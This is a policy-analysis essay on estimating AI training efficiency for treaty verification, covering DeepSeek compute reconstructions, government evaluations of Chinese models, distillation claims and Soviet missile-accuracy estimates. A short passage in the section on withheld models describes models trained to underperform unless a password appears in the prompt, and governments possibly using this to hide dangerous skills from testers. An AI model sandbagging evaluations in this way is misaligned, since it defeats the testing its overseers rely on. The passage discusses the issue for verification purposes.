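If DeepSeek had released nothing, a government would have had to rely on spies, former employees and evidence about hardware. DeepSeek boasted in job adverts of access to tens of thousands of chips, which helps outsiders estimate its chip count but doesn't reveal its training recipe. Inspectors who had seen the cluster and its logs could have estimated the training compute fairly well and still misjudged the model's performance. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3. Llama 3 70B scored 66.4 on MMLU-Pro, so inspectors who used Meta's recipe as their reference would have expected V3 to score lower, but V3 scored 75.9.

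A covert project would resemble this last case. The successful reconstruction of V3 is therefore good evidence that analysts can assess a training recipe when they have a detailed report, but it is not evidence that they could do so without one.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation of models in April 2026, again with open weights and a report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, Pro and Flash, and gives enough information to apply the six-times rule.

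| | Parameters used per fragment | Fragments of training data | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Flash used about three-quarters of V3's pretraining compute, yet its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, and DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best American models.

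These figures are less complete than V3's. The rule covers only pretraining, and V4 also had elaborate post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used them to teach a single model. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* also describes the report as vague about its training data, since it names no datasets.

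V3's report gave its chip-hours in the abstract and its costs in the introduction. The opening of V4's report and its description of pretraining give no chip-hours, cluster size or cost, so an analyst can't use them to check the first calculation against the hardware and can only estimate the chip-hours from V3's training speed. At that speed, V4-Pro would have needed between 7 and 8 million H800 hours, or about five months on the old cluster of 2,048 chips, though DeepSeek probably used a larger cluster.

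The type of chip is also uncertain. In the personal newsletter *DeepSeek V4*, zerofuturetech notes that DeepSeek's report doesn't name the hardware used for pretraining, and guesses that it was Nvidia's because Nvidia's software is more mature. DeepSeek tested one of its techniques for running experts on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and reported that it sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times.

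Evidence that developers can train large models on Huawei chips is more limited. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng wrote that Chinese chips worked well for inference but still had problems with training (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). DeepSeek has since published more of its software for Ascend chips. The latest release, in December 2026, is the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, which covers only inference (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

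DeepSeek's V5 may be harder for outsiders to reconstruct than V3. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make the Ascend 950 the main training chip for the next model. A Chinese newspaper reported the plan, citing unnamed industry sources, and DeepSeek may not carry it out. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028 because it can't buy all the computing it needs. Analysts couldn't assume that DeepSeek's 39 percent utilisation on H800s would carry over to Ascend chips. If DeepSeek also stopped publishing the size of its training data, outsiders who knew the exact number of chips would still be unsure how much compute had gone into the model, and therefore how efficient its recipe was.

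## Tests of Chinese models and the problem of distillation

Once a developer releases a model, other governments can test it even if the developer publishes no report. The United States does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Its tests show fairly well what released Chinese models can do and how many months behind American models they are. The tests show much less about how efficiently Chinese developers train, partly because some of those developers have reportedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

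### CAISI's first tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, scored lower than the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it only modestly better than V3.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on seven of the eight benchmarks.

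| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

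GPT-5 and the two Chinese models score within a point of each other on MMLU-Pro, the exam that Mertens and colleagues used for their regression, but GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as either Chinese model. An analyst who used only MMLU-Pro would conclude that the Chinese companies had matched GPT-5, and would give their training recipes credit for it.

### The 2026 tests

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from different tests, it borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

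p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured how many months separated the lines.

It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That gap means a 14-fold difference in odds, so V4 Pro would solve about 7 percent of tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

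CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released in June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It did not say how many months GLM-5.2 lagged behind U.S. models, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

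| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32, partly estimated | 39 | 71 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 100 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI tested it together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but only on cybersecurity, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models got past step 28. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the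 target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

Moonshot improved quickly. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The model came out in October, four months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and performed about as well on three new simulated networks (UK AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

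### How many months behind

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's nearest figure for 2026 covers open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. In May, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. It also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would represent about seven months. The lag can be shorter than that because it counts the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Just after closed models jump ahead, the gap in points is large but the lag is still short.

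| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6, from release dates |
| UK AISI | Open and closed, cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, cyberattacks | About 4, from release dates |

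Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts define a lag. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing the Chinese model with the weaker American one overstates the lag, while using the stronger one understates it. The newsletter prefers to compare smooth trend lines, as CAISI does.

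Kimi K3 convinced some observers that the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have vanished. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* These assessments referred to general rankings, in which Kimi K3 trailed only the newest American models. It did much worse in cybersecurity tests published the same month. Opinion had shifted again by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

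### From a lag to an efficiency estimate

A lag alone says nothing about efficiency, since a country might be behind because it has fewer chips, worse training recipes or both. An analyst who also knows the training compute can separate the two:

Efficiency advantage = (leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ g^(L ÷ 12)

L is the lag in months, and g is the factor by which the whole field's efficiency grows each year. Dividing by g^(L ÷ 12) removes the progress that any developer could have made since the leader trained its model.

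Suppose a rival matches the leader's model of seven months ago with a tenth of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress over those seven months accounts for a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 5.3 is the rival's apparent advantage over the leader's current recipe, assuming the leader has kept pace with the field. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, including doubling times of 5 and 14 months, which are close to the ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval.

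| Growth of the field's efficiency | Factor explained by progress | Factor left for the rival's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Doubling every 14 months | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold a year | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold a year | 10.9 | 0.9 |

At the highest published rate, the rival's recipe is slightly worse than the leader's. If a prohibited system would take two years to train with the leader's recipe, training it on the same chips with the rival's recipe would take about three months in the first row of the table and 26 months in the last, even though the evidence about the rival is the same in both rows.

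Uncertainty about the lag affects the estimate less than an error in the compute ratio, which changes it proportionally. If efficiency triples each year, the shortest and longest lags in Epoch AI's data, four and 14 months, leave factors of 6.9 and 2.8.

Comparisons of real models depend heavily on which models are chosen. Epoch AI lists index scores next to estimates of training compute, so an analyst can compare the compute used for American and Chinese models with nearly equal scores. The last column adjusts for release dates by assuming that efficiency triples each year.

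| DeepSeek model (score) | American model (score) | American compute ÷ DeepSeek compute | DeepSeek's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 (139.3) | xAI's Grok 3, February 2025 (138.7) | 88 | 95 |
| Updated R1, May 2025 (141.8) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (141.6) | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| R1, January 2025 (139.3) | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 (139.6) | 1.2 | 2.2 |

DeepSeek's recipe looks 95 times as efficient as xAI's but only about twice as efficient as OpenAI's. Most of the difference between those two ratios reflects how much compute the American companies used, so comparing one Chinese model with one American model can't show how efficiently each country trains its models.

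Epoch AI's confidence grades also imply that its compute estimates could be off by a factor of three for the updated R1 and a factor of ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the errors are independent, the ratio could be off by a factor of about 13 either way, which would put DeepSeek's advantage over Anthropic somewhere between 0.5 and 80.

Analysts often can't calculate the training compute of the newest Chinese models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but NVIDIA, which hosts the model, describes the size of its training data as "undisclosed". Without that figure, analysts can't use the usual rule to estimate training compute.

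### Why a cheap model may not have been cheap to train

When training compute is unknown, what a model costs to use is an unreliable guide to how efficiently it was trained. CAISI's results on which country's model was cheaper to use mostly reversed within a year. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In the 2026 test, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

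These are costs to the customer, which CAISI calculated from the developers' prices. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million word fragments of output, against $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A company can set its prices below its costs. DeepSeek recently raised more than $7 billion, which would let it subsidise its prices, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* notes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the CCP, says leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment and subsidised computing.

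Testers can avoid the pricing problem if a model's weights are open. CAISI already runs Chinese models on chips it rents, so it could record how much chip time each task takes. That would measure inference efficiency directly.

Measuring how efficiently a model runs still wouldn't show how efficiently it was trained, because developers can trade one for the other. A small model trained on a lot of data can match a larger one trained on less. The small model needs less compute to run, but the extra data adds to the compute needed for training. DeepSeek's V4-Flash needs roughly a third of V3's compute to produce an answer of the same length, but its pretraining took about three-quarters as much compute as V3's. An inspector who assumed that training efficiency had improved as much as inference efficiency would overestimate the improvement in training by a factor of about two.

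### Withheld models and inflated scores

CAISI can test only the models it can obtain. A Chinese company or government might have a better one it hasn't released, and the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. American companies hold models back too. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that the best internal model matters more than the best public one in a race to automate AI research. The real lag is longer than the public one if American companies withhold more than Chinese ones, and shorter if they withhold less.

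A developer could also release a model trained to underperform. Researchers have trained models to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, and a government could use the same method to hide a dangerous skill. A little further training often restores the hidden ability. Testers can try this on a model with open weights, but not on one they can reach only through an online service.

Even without deception, a tester can miss part of what a model can do. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, for its mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. To catch mistakes in its own setup, CAISI reproduces some of the developer's published scores before relying on its results. This check works as long as the developer wants its models to score well. Companies do today because they compete for customers, but a country under a compute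 limit would have a reason to look inefficient. If its public models seemed to need a lot of compute, other countries would be less likely to demand a lower limit. The scores of a treaty partner's public models are therefore best treated as a lower bound on what it can build.

Developers can also make a model look better than it is by tuning it for well-known benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

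The two software tests in the earlier table fit this explanation. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. GLM-5.2 had almost the same pattern. But the two tests use different tasks, so some of the contrast may reflect real weaknesses in the models. Outsiders also can't check whether PortBench is a fair test, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. The Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published the 2025 evaluation.

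In the earlier example, the rival's efficiency advantage would be 8.3 with a two-month lag and 4.8 with an eight-month lag. Tuning for benchmarks could therefore make a recipe look nearly twice as efficient, not counting any direct effect on which models are compared.

### How distillation distorts the estimate

Distillation creates a different problem, because a student model can gain real abilities with little compute by learning from a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer may have needed a lot of compute for the experiments and training that made those answers possible, but analysts don't count it toward the student's total.

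If the rival in the example had used the leader's model as a teacher, counting the teacher's training in full would raise the rival's total from one unit of compute to 11. Instead of being 5.3 times as efficient as the leader, it would be about half as efficient. This goes too far the other way, since the leader would have trained the teacher anyway and millions of other people use it. For an estimate of breakout time, the useful quantity is how much compute the rival would have needed without a teacher. If that is d times what it actually used:

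Independent efficiency advantage = apparent advantage ÷ d

If d were three, to take an illustrative number, the rival's advantage would shrink from 5.3 to 1.8. If d were above 5.3, the rival would be less efficient than the leader. To measure d, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers. No Chinese company has published such an experiment for a leading model.

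### The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract the outputs of American models and had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

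According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations later supported these claims, finding that major Chinese developers had used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers, so some of the help may have come through ordinary business.

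The scale of the campaigns suggests that distillation could have replaced only part of the training. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 word fragments each, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion, or about 0.2 percent of the data that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A developer would still have to do the pretraining, which takes most of the compute used to train a model like V3.

Post-training needs much less data. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, were enough to turn several smaller models into strong reasoners. MiniMax had 16 times that many exchanges with Claude and Moonshot had four times as many, so either company could have gained a lot from them. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the 800,000. These may have been valuable if DeepSeek chose them carefully, but they are a weak explanation for its overall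 efficiency. But Anthropic could count only exchanges from accounts it had detected, and DeepSeek may have used other American models more heavily.

A count of exchanges also doesn't show what a company did with the answers or how much its models improved. The accusers had an interest in making these claims, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused and the House committee was arguing for new restrictions. Some of the efficiency clearly came from elsewhere, such as V3's architecture, which DeepSeek couldn't have copied from a chatbot's answers.

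The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores implied. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from the answers it gets, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks. But three months later, Moonshot reached the level of Claude Mythos 5 in a similar kind of test by post-training the same model further. It had either found its own way to teach these skills or found a model that would answer questions about attacks.

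### Whether the advantage would survive a treaty

An agreement could cut a country off from stronger models by closing foreign accounts or stopping the development of those models. The effect would depend on what the country was trying to build. To reproduce an existing model, it could still use the answers it had already collected and any open models it had downloaded, which no one could take back. Its training efficiency would probably fall only gradually.

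A prohibited system, by contrast, would have no stronger model to learn from. The country could train specialist models and use them to teach a general one, as DeepSeek did for V4, but it would have to train those specialists with its own compute. Any efficiency it had gained from foreign teachers would be of little use for the final step. Existing models could still help in other ways, by writing code or proposing experiments.

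Breakout time therefore depends on the advantage that remains after dividing by d. In the example, a two-year training run takes about four and a half months if the apparent advantage of 5.3 is entirely the rival's own, and nearly 14 months if distillation accounts for a factor of three. A government that ignored distillation might reject an agreement that would have given it enough warning. If it wrongly assumed that the rival was merely copying, it would expect nearly 14 months of warning but have less than five.

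The current crackdown on distillation could provide some evidence, because Chinese developers should fall further behind as access becomes harder if they depend heavily on American models. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag is consistent with this, but he also cites export controls and chips that are still maturing, either of which could have the same effect. UK AISI found in December 2026 that the gap in cyberattack skills had "broadly held" since July. To separate the effect of restricted access to American models from the effect of limits on chips, analysts would need to know how much compute each new Chinese model took to train. Moonshot has not disclosed enough about Kimi K3 for them to work this out.

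## Soviet missile accuracy and the limits of intelligence estimates

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem during the Cold War. They could count Soviet missiles well, but the danger those missiles posed to American ones depended on their accuracy, which satellite photographs could not show. The agencies overestimated that accuracy for years, even though they could intercept radio signals from Soviet test flights. Outsiders assessing a rival's training recipe have no comparable signal to work from.

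### What the treaties counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. The second, SALT II, allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. No more than 1,320 of them could carry multiple warheads aimed at separate targets. The two governments also agreed to keep a shared database of ten categories, listed in the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). All are numbers of launchers, bombers or missiles, and none concerns accuracy. Article X let both sides modernise their weapons.

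The American count of Soviet missiles was very accurate. *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* (Gordon, July 1985) reported that the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles and 360 SS-19s, the two types that most worried American planners. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) cites records with the same 1985 totals from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence official. Forecasts were much less accurate. In 1981 and 1982, American agencies expected about 10,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500.

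### Why accuracy mattered more than explosive power

Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. To destroy a missile in a hardened underground silo, a warhead has to explode within some distance R, which grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield. If misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

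P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)^2)

Suppose R is 300 metres, a figure chosen for illustration, and the CEP is 400 metres. The warhead then has a 32 percent chance of destroying the silo. Doubling its yield raises R to 378 metres and the chance to 46 percent, while halving the CEP raises the chance to 79 percent. Reaching 79 percent through yield alone would require a warhead eight times as powerful.

### How the estimates went wrong

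A missile on a test flight radios measurements to its engineers, who won't get the missile back to examine. This telemetry can include the acceleration of each stage and the moment each warhead separates. American analysts intercepted Soviet telemetry and tried to work out how well the guidance system performed. They still had to make assumptions, because even if they knew where a warhead had landed, they might not know exactly where the Soviet crew had aimed it.

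Early estimates had depended even more on assumptions. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified assessment of an early Soviet missile, describes the data on accuracy as "far from exact" and says analysts relied heavily on comparisons with American technology. An analyst who assumes that a rival's training recipe resembles the public ones is relying on a similar comparison.

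The table compares American estimates for the SS-19 with the Soviet records that Podvig studied.

| Version of the SS-19 | Date of estimate | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1974 | 470 metres | 650 metres |
| First | After 1976 | 400 metres | 650 metres |
| Improved | Late 1970s | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Improved | 1985 | About 400 metres | 350 to 430 metres |

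The 1974 estimate already overrated the missile, and the next revision overrated it further. In 1976 the government had asked a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, to reassess the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* argues that both the panel and the CIA's later estimates leaned towards the worst case on accuracy.

A larger error followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts had expected a new generation in the early to mid-1980s, with a CEP of about 280 metres. Podvig thinks the analysts mistook the improved missiles for that generation and assumed they were at least as accurate as forecast. The error therefore came from expectations about the pace of Soviet progress as well as from poor measurements.

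An error of less than twofold in CEP greatly changed the apparent danger. With R still at 300 metres and two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos, a CEP of 220 metres leaves about 76 silos intact, while a CEP of 400 metres leaves about 460. Both figures ignore missiles that fail to launch. In 1978 the agencies themselves projected that even fewer, no more than about 17 of America's 1,000 silo-based missiles, would survive such an attack in 1988.

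These estimates helped create the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Bunn and Tsipis trace the idea to the 1977 tests and to simplified calculations of their consequences. It became a main argument for the MX, a new American missile. According to Gordon, it also affected the SALT negotiations. The Carter administration had focused on limiting the SS-18, but after the new estimate it was willing to accept an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the SS-19.

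In 1985 the CIA raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP to around 400 metres. A Pentagon official told Gordon that even two warheads would now give "low confidence of killing a silo". Published accounts disagree about the size of the change. Gordon's source described an increase of "better than a third", while Podvig cites a history that gives an increase from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or 75 percent. Both accounts give nearly the same new figure, and the Soviet records support it.

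The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency rejected the revision in a footnote. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) explains that the agencies generally used the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. Some officials thought the change mattered little in practice because they still considered the SS-18 accurate enough to destroy silos. Soviet records list a CEP of 370 metres for the SS-18 of that period, so it was barely more accurate than the SS-19.

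The Soviet figures are limited because they come from one official's papers and the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. American analysts were right that Soviet engineers could eventually reach a CEP of 220 metres, but the missiles that did so were deployed in 1988, and the government had decided to develop them only in 1983. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely achieved in 1991 what American agencies believed it had achieved a decade earlier. For a government estimating breakout time, that ten-year error matters more than the error in the CEP estimate.

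The agencies also misjudged the strength of Soviet missile silos, which was hidden too. They estimated that the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even 15,000 to 25,000. According to Soviet records, none was built for more than 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. So although the agencies knew how many silos there were, they overestimated how many missiles would survive an American attack.

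### Rules about telemetry

Either side could make the other's estimates worse by encrypting the telemetry from its missile tests. SALT II allowed encryption unless it "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Since the treaty set no limit on accuracy, a government could argue that it was free to encrypt signals bearing only on accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the treaty never specified which data the other side needed, so the country conducting a test decided what to encrypt. President Reagan cited encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations when he abandoned the agreement in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

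The 1991 START treaty had much more detailed rules. Each side had to hand over recordings of its telemetry within 50 days of a test flight, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary hosted by FAS. The parties later extended this deadline to 65 days, according to the amended protocol on FAS's site. Each side also had to explain the format of its data, show the other how to play the tapes and let it acquire the equipment. Without these requirements, a country could have complied by delivering tapes that nobody else could read.

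Each side also had to provide a profile of the missile's acceleration, which helped the other side calculate how heavy a payload the missile could carry and how many warheads it had released. The rules allowed encryption on no more than two flights a year of one existing type of missile, with some leeway for retired types. They never allowed encryption of data about the missile's stages. But a country didn't have to take any particular measurement.

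Even START was less helpful for estimating accuracy. Countries didn't have to explain the format of signals from the re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead down to its target. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, excluded re-entry vehicle data from the exchange altogether, according to the Department of Defense. Governments shared the data needed to verify the limits they had agreed, which did not cover accuracy.

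### What could replace telemetry for training recipes

A training run also produces a stream of measurements, including the model's loss at each step, but they stay on the developer's own network. A missile test is much easier to observe. SALT II named each side's test ranges and required advance notice of many launches, so the other side knew where, and often when, to listen. An outsider studying a secret training recipe has to combine weaker sources.

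Governments rarely publish what their spies and hackers find out about AI. The table therefore sets out what each source could plausibly provide.

| Source | What it could reveal | Age of the information | How a state could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Design, amount of data, sometimes chip-hours | Often months old | Require approval before publication |
| Released weights | Architecture, size and abilities | Fixed when training ended | Ban open releases |
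| Recruited researchers | Practical skills and failed experiments | Dates from when they left | Restrict travel and job changes |
| Human sources inside a project | Current work and secret projects | Days or weeks old | Watch staff and divide up the work |
| Cyber collection | Code, data and training logs | Potentially current | Isolate the network |

A paper can contain enough detail to reconstruct a training run, as DeepSeek's report on V3 did, but the developer decides what to include. Published weights are harder to misrepresent because anyone can examine them, but they don't show how much data the model was trained on.

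People can supply some of what papers omit. A researcher who has changed employers knows which ideas failed at the old one, and this can save the new one many experiments. But that knowledge goes out of date as quickly as the results of inspecting the recipe would. A current employee has newer information but may know only one part of the project, and could be repeating rumours or working for the other side.

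Stolen training code would be the closest equivalent to missile telemetry, and could be more informative. A government could run the code on its own chips, starting at a small scale, and measure its efficiency directly. It would still need to confirm that the rival used that version. A rival could also keep its best training method on an isolated network, or on paper until it was needed.

Neither spying nor hacking could easily become part of a treaty. SALT II prohibited interference with satellites and other "national technical means", which work from outside the other country's territory. Governments are unlikely to give foreign spies and hackers the same protection. A government that used stolen code to accuse a rival would also risk revealing how it got the code, and the rival could then fix the weakness.

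Evidence about a training recipe can be as valuable as the recipe itself. A training log, with the code needed to interpret it, could give a competitor the same efficiency within weeks, whereas learning that a missile has a CEP of 400 metres doesn't enable anyone to build its guidance system. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies a wider finding from arms control research that access which reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. An information exchange modelled on START would therefore be much harder to accept for AI, unless inspectors could check the information inside the laboratory without taking it home.

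### Whether Chinese developers are becoming less open

China has made it harder for AI researchers to travel. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, summarises a Bloomberg report that the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. In September the government extended the restrictions to some executives' spouses and children, who now need permission even for short trips. The report relies on unnamed sources, but published rules are consistent with it.

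Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they violate technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also quotes the consultancy Trivium, which sees the rules as a sign of how serious China is about preventing transfers of technology and know-how. China's internet regulator says the rules don't target ordinary travellers, but a researcher can't easily tell in advance whether a technical conversation abroad might count as an export.

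In July, Reuters reported that the government had also discussed with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions those talks and reports the next step, a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies.

China's commerce ministry (商务部 2026) published the draft on 16 October and accepted comments until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering covered transfers immediately. Covered transfers include selling or licensing a technology to a foreign company and letting a foreign owner take control of it. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers.

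New open-source releases would still be possible. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, quotes the ministry as saying that they would qualify for automatic licences, approved practically as soon as the exporter files. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. The requirement is light for now, but it would give the government advance notice of releases and a procedure it could later tighten.

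The draft's thresholds also show how hard it is to define an advanced model by its hardware. According to 南风窗 (2026), a Chinese magazine, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its pretraining took about a tenth of the FLOP threshold. It would meet only the ranking criterion, since the magazine counts it among the top ten. That criterion lets the drafters cover models trained efficiently enough to stay under the compute threshold, though V4-Pro itself is exempt because its weights are public.

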